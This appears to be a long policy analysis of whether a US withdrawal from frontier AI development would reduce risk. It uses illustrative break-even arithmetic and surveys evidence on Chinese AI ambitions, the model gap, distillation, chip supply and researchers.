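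In their model, the danger depends on the most capable system anywhere. If the United States led by six months and stopped, and China continued at the speed it would have had in a race, the frontier would from then on be six months behind where it would otherwise have been. That would give safety research an extra half year. The benefit would be larger if China chose to wait for safety research, as it might if the danger was high, since a disaster would also end China's own gains. The model assumes that safety research proceeds at a fixed speed, so it leaves out the possibility that an American exit would slow that research and reduce the benefit.

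The ability to start again also matters, because a country that has dismantled its laboratories cannot threaten to race. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can keep both sides developing at a restrained pace now, and that this restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer. Abraham and colleagues find something similar in a model where countries choose their pace in repeated rounds, any of which might bring AGI. Restraint can last if each country expects the other to respond to acceleration by accelerating permanently, and if steady work brings enough benefit in the meantime.

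*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike all make matters worse. Cooperation can become possible once Root adds risks that threaten everyone, such as misaligned AI.

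### A break-even example

None of these models compares a race with a world in which the United States has withdrawn and China might never build superintelligence. Extending the earlier inequality, qk < 1, to a race that either country might win makes that comparison possible. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

Count loss of control as a harm of 1. Let r be the chance of it if both countries race, and r′ the chance if China builds superintelligence alone. Let λ be the harm of a Chinese victory with control intact (the earlier w, renamed to keep it apart from W). As before, P is the chance that the United States wins if it races, and q is the chance that China builds superintelligence anyway. An American victory with control intact does no harm for now. The expected harm if both race is

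r + (1 − r)(1 − P)λ,

and if the United States leaves it is

q[r′ + (1 − r′)λ].

With r = 0.15, P = 0.9 and λ = 0.3, the expected harm from a race is 0.1755. If China takes somewhat more care when it builds alone, so that r′ is 0.10, the expected harm from a Chinese superintelligence is 0.37. Leaving is then safer only if q is below 0.1755/0.37, or about 0.47, so the United States would have to think China more likely than not to fail or choose not to build.

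That threshold changes with λ and r′:

| Harm of a Chinese victory (λ) | r′ = 0.05 | r′ = 0.10 | r′ = 0.15 | r′ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Always safer to leave | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

When λ is 0.5, how careful China is about safety hardly matters, because most of the harm comes from a Chinese victory that goes to plan, but when λ is 0.1, it can determine whether the US should withdraw. If λ is 0.3 and China is certain to build, withdrawing would not be the better choice even if China's safety were perfect.

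Katzke and Futerman give an example that fits the same formula. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It builds because 10% is less than 20%. Here λ is 1, and the threshold for q is 10%. They contrast this with the view of the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. If λ were 0.1, which is closer to Compton's view, and China also had a 10% risk of losing control, the threshold would be about 53%, and the United States should hold back.

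So far the formula has treated an American victory as harmless. If a superintelligence under American control would cause expected harm m, through a coup at home or domination abroad, the harm of a race rises by (1 − r)Pm. With m at 0.1, a third of the harm of a Chinese victory, the threshold in the original example rises from 0.47 to 0.68. With m above about 0.25, leaving is safer even if China is certain to build. The threshold also rises if the US is less likely to win, because it then gives up less by leaving. With P at 0.5 instead of 0.9, and m at 0, the threshold is 0.75.

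The calculation omits the benefits of superintelligence, which count against any policy that prevents or postpones it. It also treats q as fixed and omits the value of delay, the risk of war with or without an American programme, and the chance that a third country builds superintelligence.

The positions on withdrawal part over these quantities:

- how likely China is to build superintelligence if the United States does not, and how much later it would do so;
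- how likely loss of control is if both countries race;
- how much more or less careful China would be without an American rival;
- how bad Chinese dominance would be compared with loss of control;
- how likely the United States is to win if it stays in the race;
- how much harm an American superintelligence could do in the hands of whoever controlled it.

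## Is China trying to build superintelligence?

The chance that China would build superintelligence without the United States, called q above, depends partly on whether anyone in China is trying to. Several companies say they want to build general or even superhuman intelligence, but the government mostly wants factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, and Chinese companies invest far less at the frontier than American ones do.

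A country could also reach superintelligence without racing for it. Companies that improve their models every few months to win customers might eventually get there, though later than a national crash programme would.

### What the companies say

The clearest Chinese statement that superintelligence is the goal came from Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, in a speech at the company's cloud conference in September 2025. He said that AGI was certain to arrive and would be only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. He described three stages in which AI first learns from human knowledge until it can reason, then uses tools to act on people's behalf, and finally learns directly from the physical world and improves itself until it surpasses people. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would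 spend more.

Wu also sells cloud computing, so when he presents a roadmap to superintelligence, he is also forecasting demand for his product. The data centres in his budget will serve customers as well as train models, so the total does not show how much Alibaba will spend on frontier AI.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has less commercial reason to promote AGI. He told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal and that a shortage of advanced chips, rather than money, held it back. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, has named the same goal. So has the head of Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai abroad, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

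These companies have kept producing strong general-purpose models. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused concern in Washington, which Chan (2026) discusses in the podcast *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*. But Chinese laboratories have let anyone download and run many of their best models. A company that expected the first superintelligence to dominate the world would have good reason to keep its work secret. Openness makes more sense for a company that is behind and wants users, though it can change its policy once it takes the lead.

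### What the state has written

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. Its main targets are for adoption, with AI agents and new smart devices meant to reach more than 70% of their potential uses by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer reports that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It resembles the 2015 "Internet Plus" plan, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population.

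The five-year plan released in March 2026 commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", without a deadline or a preferred method. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a rival to the human mind. China's main economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

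In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to general AI's development and risks. Two years later Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should become self-reliant in AI and direct its work towards applications. In September 2026 Beijing preferred the name "AI Dialogue" to Washington's "Super Intelligence", but this is weak evidence about Chinese aims because Washington uses its term for AI of every kind.

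In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near and consider current methods a promising step that will probably not be enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and find it unclear whether China's leaders even want AGI as Americans define it.

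The documents have limits as evidence. China's 2017 plan for AI set the goal of becoming a world leader by 2030, so China is competing in some kind of race even if it isn't aiming for superintelligence. Public plans also exist to instruct ministries and local officials, so they are good evidence of what most of the state is working on, but they would not mention a secret programme that a small part of it might be preparing.

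### Where the money goes

The US spends much more on AI than China does. In the podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, hosted by Hass (2026), Kyle Chan cited estimates that American spending on data centres and other computing infrastructure would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) mentions a Chinese government announcement of one trillion yuan for AI and robotics. That is roughly $140 billion, a seventh of the American estimate for a single year, and it covers much besides frontier models. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised, including from its stock market listing, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI.

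Few of these totals separate frontier training from applications. A company can use the same data centre to train a model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. Chan describes the difference qualitatively, saying that American companies spend to reach AGI while Chinese ones compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in machines. Claims about spending also depend on what the speaker counts. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

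Low spending does not necessarily mean low ambition, because Chinese laboratories cannot freely buy the best chips and have less capital. A company that badly wanted superintelligence but could get only a tenth as many chips as OpenAI would spend much less. How it allocated the chips it had would be better evidence of its priorities.

How the state treats compute is therefore more informative. A serious national project at the American scale would need to pool China's scattered chips, and Transformer finds no concerted effort to do this. Beijing could order it regardless of export controls, but as far as outsiders can tell, it has not.

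### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" makes the sceptics' case most fully. It argues that the race to superintelligence and lasting world dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds the strong version of the story almost exclusively in the West. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Loke accept that the two countries are rivals in AI, as in other fields, but he denies that China has entered a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance.

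Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, traces how the story spread. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that rules on facial recognition could cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every policy the company wanted.

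This history shows that American companies had a motive to exaggerate, but they could still be right about China. The sceptical sources are also less independent of one another than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the paper, co-wrote the article in The Wire China and worked on the research behind Transformer's account, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on him. They conclude, more guardedly, that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

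Other China specialists have separately reached a similar view. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Chan told Hass that China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". On the same programme, R. David Edelman, a former White House official, agreed that Beijing is pursuing applications, but he thought a race was "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States. In the United States, he saw the race more as a justification for policies that people wanted anyway.

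### The case for taking Chinese ambitions seriously

William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) draw the opposite conclusion from some of the same facts, and see wide adoption as one of the routes to AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) describes Chinese scientists who doubt that bigger language models will lead to general intelligence and who are looking for other routes, with state support. *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) describes a plan to spread AI through a whole city's industry and services, where it would learn from the real world and so might become general.

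Transformer also reports that opinion in China varies. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is sceptical of scaling up language models. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, believe that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. Transformer takes this variety as a sign that China is not running a single race, while the CSET analysts see a country pursuing several approaches in case some fail.

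The CSET evidence shows that parts of the Chinese state support work on general intelligence, and that anyone who watches only the largest language models could miss progress. It does not show urgency. The state is funding several routes modestly, as one would expect if it found AGI interesting but distant. Funding sources don't explain the disagreement either, since Transformer notes that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded both CSET and Transformer itself.

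China's present aims may also be a poor guide to its later ones. Aschenbrenner's argument did not depend on China racing in 2024, because he expected the Party to "wake up" to AGI once its importance became plain. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise predicts that China will watch American progress closely. DeepSeek answered o1 in about four months, which shows how fast one company can change direction after a rival has proved that a method works. A government could not build data centres that quickly, but it could take over those its companies already run.

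Beijing could also hide a change of mind. A very large new data centre is hard to conceal, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but outsiders would find it much harder to notice a secret training run inside an ordinary commercial one. There are small signs that Chinese officials already consider the field sensitive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites reports that officials warned leading AI figures against travelling to the United States, in case the Americans pressed them for secrets or detained them. These warnings are consistent with a hidden programme, but also with ordinary distrust between rivals. The absence of visible evidence should therefore lower the estimated probability that China is racing now, but it is weak evidence of what China would do in five years.

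### Chinese support for limits

Some prominent Chinese scientists want the most dangerous work stopped. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, joined Yoshua Bengio and other Western scientists in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This would rule out the last stage of Wu's roadmap, at least if the AI carried it out alone.

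Officials use softer language. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that countries could not safely press the accelerator without working brakes, and warned against disorderly competition. That July, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance and called for keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable. Xi similarly said in Shenzhen that AI must remain under human control, but none of the three has proposed that China stop short of superintelligence.

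A country that is behind gives up little by talking of restraint. In an online discussion started by a user called DMMF, who asked whether China would really build AGI if Western laboratories stopped, one contributor calls such talk "sour grapes" and predicts that if China were close to AGI, its government would boast of leading the world into a prosperous future. This is speculation, but nobody has yet seen Chinese officials support limits that would make China lose a lead.

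American behaviour affects how easily people in China can argue for limits on AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to press for guardrails. A US withdrawal would remove that difficulty. But advocates of limits would also lose their strongest proposal, a limit that binds both countries, and would have to ask China to give up an advantage that nobody else was seeking.

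### What Beijing might do if the United States left

China has up to three reasons to build the most capable AI: to use it at home, to gain power over other countries, and to avoid facing an American monopoly. A US exit would not change the first reason. It would strengthen the second, because the US would no longer be competing, and remove most of the third.

The evidence cited by sceptics, who deny that China is racing, suggests that its main priority at present is using AI at home. If so, an American exit would not change Chinese behaviour much. Ministries would go on promoting adoption, and companies would go on improving their models. An exit would slow China most if fear of America drove the Chinese effort, but the sceptics don't believe it does, so they cannot easily argue that China would stop if the United States did.

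A better version of the argument concerns a race that has not begun. Arbel and Tokson, like the essay *Against Aschenbrenner*, suggest that talk of a race can create one, because each country treats the other's investment as a threat and invests more. If so, an American exit would prevent a future Chinese crash programme, though ordinary commercial progress would continue. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, goes further in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, where he told Lindsay that the common belief that China would not slow down if America did was "complete BS".

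In the thread he began, DMMF suggests that powerful AI might threaten the Party and its ideology, so the Party might not want it. One commenter asks why leaders would fear an AGI they controlled, when AI already helps them keep power at home and could help them project it abroad. Another says that whether China would build AGI depends on the period, because it very likely would not within a year but probably would if left alone for a century.

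A US withdrawal would also give Chinese companies a commercial reason to develop frontier models, whatever Beijing wanted. Edelman told Hass that American businesses already use Chinese open models, often without advertising it, because these can cost 5% as much as American ones. If American laboratories stopped, Chinese models would in time be the best as well as the cheapest. Chinese companies could then charge more and spend the income on training.

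China's reaction would also depend on how its leaders interpreted the US withdrawal. Ó hÉigeartaigh observes that officials who think superintelligence is near and officials who think it is a fantasy may support similar policies for different reasons, which makes their actions easy to misread. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if governments had disagreed widely about what the bomb could do. Chinese leaders who doubted superintelligence might see the withdrawal as a commercial mistake or a trick. If they took superintelligence seriously, the withdrawal would be strong evidence that a well-informed rival thought the technology was enormously powerful, and they might conclude that it was too dangerous to build or that it was worth having.

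A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the government's choice. Over some fixed period, let f be the chance that Chinese companies reach superintelligence through ordinary commercial work, and g the chance that a state crash programme succeeds if they do not. Then

q = f + (1 − f)g.

Suppose, for illustration, that f and g are both 0.3, which makes q 0.51. If a US withdrawal halved g, because Beijing no longer felt threatened, q would fall to about 0.41. If it raised g to 0.5, because Beijing saw an opportunity, q would rise to 0.65. The break-even value in the earlier example was about 0.47, so the government's response alone could decide whether withdrawal was the safer choice. With f at 0.5, however, q would be at least 0.5, above the break-even value, even if Beijing did nothing. f also depends on how far Chinese companies could get without American work to learn from.

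### Telling the two responses apart

Some of the possible evidence would be visible from outside China.

| What to watch | If Beijing were seizing the open field | If it no longer had a rival to match |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The state gathers them into one or two training projects | Companies keep them and use most of them to serve customers |
| Official plans | Superintelligence gets a deadline and a budget | The wording stays at "explore", or disappears |
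| Publication | The leading laboratories stop releasing their best models and methods | Open releases continue |
| Researchers | The state recruits people from the closed American laboratories and restricts their travel | They move between companies and publish freely |
| Diplomacy | Beijing refuses to discuss limits on training | Beijing offers limits of its own |

The clearest sign that China was trying to build superintelligence, rather than to spread AI through its economy, would be the pooling of chips, because this would take them away from the factories and offices that the AI Plus plan is meant to serve. New data centres and a larger AI budget would not distinguish the two aims, since wide adoption requires them too. An end to open releases would also be ambiguous, because a company might stop them simply to earn more from its models.

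The American delays of 2026 provide only a small, weak test of how Chinese companies respond when American ones slow down. Chinese companies plan their large training runs months ahead, so a faster Chinese release in early 2027 would probably reflect decisions made before Anthropic's partial delay.

Beijing's response to its companies' successes in 2024 is more revealing. Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that, by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's account in The Wire China, matched the Western frontier. Beijing then promoted AI adoption harder, through its AI Plus initiative, whereas a government waiting for its chance to win a race to AGI might have put its resources behind one of the two companies. But the United States was still developing frontier AI then, and Beijing has never had to decide how to respond to a US withdrawal.

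## Could China build it without American work to follow?

Chinese laboratories have never worked at the frontier alone. Since 2023 their models have improved about as fast as American ones, but they have learned from American models and papers and trained on American chips. If the United States withdrew, some of that help would end immediately, but some would last for years. China's pace without that help would determine how much time a US withdrawal gained, and would strongly affect the chance that China reached superintelligence at all.

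### The gap at the end of 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Newer measurements give similar figures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Epoch puts Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models four to seven months older. For most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. In April the US government's testing centre judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind.

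Impressions of the American lead have swung more than these measurements. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, which is based on users' votes, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead might have collapsed. A month later Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint American and British government assessment had found K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. People who vote on everyday answers may not notice a difference that shows up in a difficult cyberattack. By November the best Chinese model scored 47 on a widely used index of general ability, compared with 65 for the best American one, and Tom's Hardware thought China's lag could grow to nine months.

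Most of these figures date a model by its public release, so they understate the American lead, because American companies are holding models back while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead to account for this, based on its author's personal estimate, which brings the gap to about nine months.

All of these are what *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, calls backward-looking gaps. They show how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position, which depends on how fast the follower moves. The forward-looking gap is the one that matters to a country considering withdrawal, and benchmarks don't measure it.

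### What a follower gains

ChinaTalk calls fast-following "drafting", after the cyclist who rides behind another to save effort. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, gets most of the attention. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that the developer can pick the skills it wants to improve by choosing what to ask the stronger model. The method is often legitimate, and War on the Rocks points out that every AI laboratory uses it, including American ones that distil their own large models into smaller ones.

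Distillation has become more valuable as training has changed. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and learns from what works, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train on the results without repeating the trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The same article cites Anthropic's claim that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

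A large number of messages doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained from them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* says that a stronger model's answers can interact unpredictably with what the weaker model has already learned, and do not always improve it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation, and The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that the practice can preserve selected skills in a smaller system but cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Moonshot says that K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. Neither side is neutral, since the American companies making the accusations want protection from cheaper competitors and Moonshot wants to avoid sanctions.

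Published methods help followers even when they leave out details. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success shows others that something is possible and they work hard to repeat it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The leader also shows followers what is worth attempting. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a source says that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

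Followers also save money. Frontier laboratories pay high prices for new specialised datasets and for training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. Some months later, sellers often offer the same goods to more buyers at much lower prices. ChinaTalk describes a hypothetical case in which one of two identical laboratories waits and buys at a tenth of the price. That laboratory gets the same result from training and can spend the savings on something else.

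Theft is the hardest channel to assess because successful thefts leave no public record. American chips are the most visible channel, and 80,000 Hours expects them to provide about two thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027.

A US withdrawal would affect each channel differently.

| Channel | If American laboratories stopped |
|---|---|
| Distillation | Useful until Chinese models match the last American ones, provided those stay online |
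| Published methods | Old papers remain, but no new ones come from the frontier |
| Data and training environments | American sellers lose their best customers and must close or find others |
| Theft | The last models and methods remain worth stealing |
| American chips | Depends on Washington's export policy |

### What following is worth

The Institute for Progress has made the most careful estimate, which ChinaTalk describes. It starts from the 16-fold advantage in compute that the top American laboratories have over the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. That advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, or 3.25 months for each doubling. The institute then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's published experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which is what the Chinese laboratories would gain from two doublings, or four times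 as many chips.

The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch measures, which is encouraging. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in the Hindustan Times article, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that following American work saves China more than 6.5 months in total, because distillation is only one part of it. If that is right, and the true gap is nine months, China would trail by more than 15 months without American work to follow. A compute advantage worth 13 months would not fully explain that gap, so the Americans would need some other advantage too, such as better researchers.

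The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 16, and other people count compute differently. Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 covers all the AI compute in each country, whoever owns it and whatever they use it for, because he wants to know how many AI systems each country could run. The Institute for Progress wants to know how good a model the laboratories can train, so it compares the laboratories. The Federal Reserve, according to Just Security, put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and the Chinese share at 14%. Applying the same 3.25 months per doubling to each ratio gives very different leads:

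| Ratio | What it compares | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | One leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart (Parrack) | 6 months |
| 5.3 | The two countries' high-end compute (Federal Reserve) | 8 months |
| 9 | The two countries' AI compute (Parrack) | 10 months |
| 16 | The top laboratories on each side (Institute for Progress) | 13 months |

If the ratio is 3.5, compute alone accounts for nearly all of the present gap, and distillation accounts for almost none of it. There is a case for using that ratio because a single laboratory trains each model. Until we know how much compute the Chinese laboratories have, the 6.5-month estimate could be far too high.

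The 13-month figure also assumes that both sides know the same methods, because it comes from a comparison of compute. It therefore applies to a China that has lost access to American models but still learns whatever American researchers discover, not to a China working on its own.

### Two ways of slowing down

ChinaTalk uses these estimates to consider what would happen to Chinese AI in two scenarios where the US slows down. In one, the US government limits the labs' compute or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the US would then lose a good part of its lead but stay ahead, partly because China is short of chips.

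In the other scenario, the laboratories keep building at full speed but test their models for longer before releasing them. Suppose following American work saves China six months, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories then learn from models that are six months older, and the true gap stays about the same or widens. But anyone who measured the gap by release dates would see China catching up, which could frighten the US government into ending the policy. China could also still learn through channels that don't require a released model, such as spying and gossip among researchers. ChinaTalk expects the American companies to lose revenue in this scenario, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

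These scenarios are the basis for ChinaTalk's view that the US could slow down alone and probably stay ahead. The Hindustan Times article similarly compares Chinese AI to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison fails if the US stops, because Chinese laboratories, unlike a water-skier, can keep moving forward on their own.

### From slowing to leaving

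Some arithmetic shows what would change if the American frontier froze. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Let G be the present gap, in months of progress at the old American pace, and let v be China's pace on its own as a fraction of that pace. China draws level with the last American models after G/v months. If superintelligence lies a further D months of American progress beyond them, China reaches it after

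(G + D)/v

months. With G at 7, the results are:

| Months until China | v = 1 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| draws level with the last American models | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| reaches superintelligence, if D is 12 | 19 | 38 | 76 |
| reaches superintelligence, if D is 36 | 43 | 86 | 172 |

In every column, China passes the United States and keeps going. With D at 36, the United States would have arrived after 36 months if it had continued. China alone arrives seven months later if it moves at the full American pace, but more than four years later if it moves at half that pace. An American exit therefore gains very little time unless China is much slower without the United States.

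The estimates above support two values of v. If models improve mainly because everyone's compute keeps growing, having a sixteenth of the compute puts China 13 months behind but doesn't slow it down, as long as its own supply grows as fast, so v is 1. Without distillation, China would then need about 13 months to draw level, and about four years in all to make 36 months' progress beyond that. Parrack instead assumes that compute speeds up research itself, by about 1.9 times for a leading American laboratory, which implies a v of about 0.53. China would again need about 13 months to draw level, but nearly seven years in all.

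Both calculations leave out the loss of American discoveries, which would lower v. They also hold v constant, but if AI takes over more of the research, the country at the frontier may speed up, and after an American exit that would be China.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, provides a small test of what happens without distillation. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that they would not distil other companies' models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese technology blog LatePost, he said distillation would at best let the company keep closing the gap with the leaders and would make it hard to "truly surpass" them. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because of the decision, which the company can accept because it earns money elsewhere. But ByteDance gave up only one kind of help. AI Under Heaven also mentions another report that Zhang's aim was to avoid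 trouble with the White House.

The other Chinese laboratories now face a similar test, though not by choice. Anthropic says its newer safeguards have reduced the data harvested by distillers by 90–99%, though it doesn't expect them to work forever. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model, and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, the loss of American data will have slowed Zhipu less than the missed date suggests.

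### The supply of chips

If China still could not get American chips, its progress would depend largely on what its own factories could produce. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it lacks the very fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, its leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest. China has a prototype of such a machine, but Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China's growing technological ambitions* reported early in 2026 that the prototype had not yet produced a working chip. Even so, Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, thinks a Chinese company could lead the world within three to five years. He sees electricity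 as one of China's strengths and chipmaking capacity as one of its main bottlenecks. Cheap power would be more useful if China could make large numbers of less efficient chips.

For now, Chinese companies fill most of the shortfall with American hardware. In January the US government approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, but the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect China's own chipmakers. The companies instead bought more than a million graphics cards made for gaming and design, which fall just below the export limits. Smugglers supply additional hardware. After Malaysia, under American pressure, began to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, which suggests that enforcement can work.

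Renting has been the largest channel, and Washington has just moved to close it. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Guidance issued on 1 December gives some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The department will decide on licences case by case, so nobody yet knows how strict the rule will be.

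Moonshot trains its models on rented compute, mostly overseas, and the White House says it used banned American chips in Thailand for K3. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to 12 or more, and that capacity within China could not make up the difference. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would then advance at half its present pace or less. Other companies are less exposed to a loss of overseas compute. Paul Triolo told VOA that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips, and that 2027 will be critical in showing whether these systems can sustain long training runs.

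China could also pool its chips in a national project. AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute when China as a whole had about 15%. A national project with 10% would have ten times as much as DeepSeek. By the Institute for Progress's rule, that increase is worth almost 11 months of progress, which is more than the institute thinks distillation provides. However, China could make this gain only once.

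A US withdrawal would add to the pressure to loosen export controls on chips. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that training will take up about 62% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026. If both companies stopped training, they could at first use many of the freed chips to serve customers, since Amazon says it cannot meet demand for computing power this year or next. But Nvidia would lose some of its largest future orders, and it already lobbies to sell more to China. Astral Codex Ten reports a 2025 projection by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. If the government ended American frontier research and then let Nvidia sell its surplus chips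 abroad, it would speed up the only remaining competitor.

### Researchers and ideas

China has many able AI researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees there, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number are staying to work. Money is a tighter constraint than talent. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that limited capital and a shortage of compute hold back Chinese start-ups in particular (Chan).

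Chinese laboratories have also produced important ideas of their own, especially about efficiency. The best-known example is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. ChinaTalk disputes the claim that a shortage of chips makes Chinese researchers more inventive. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason for a laboratory with few chips to find new methods faster than one with many. Researchers with more compute can run more experiments to test their ideas.

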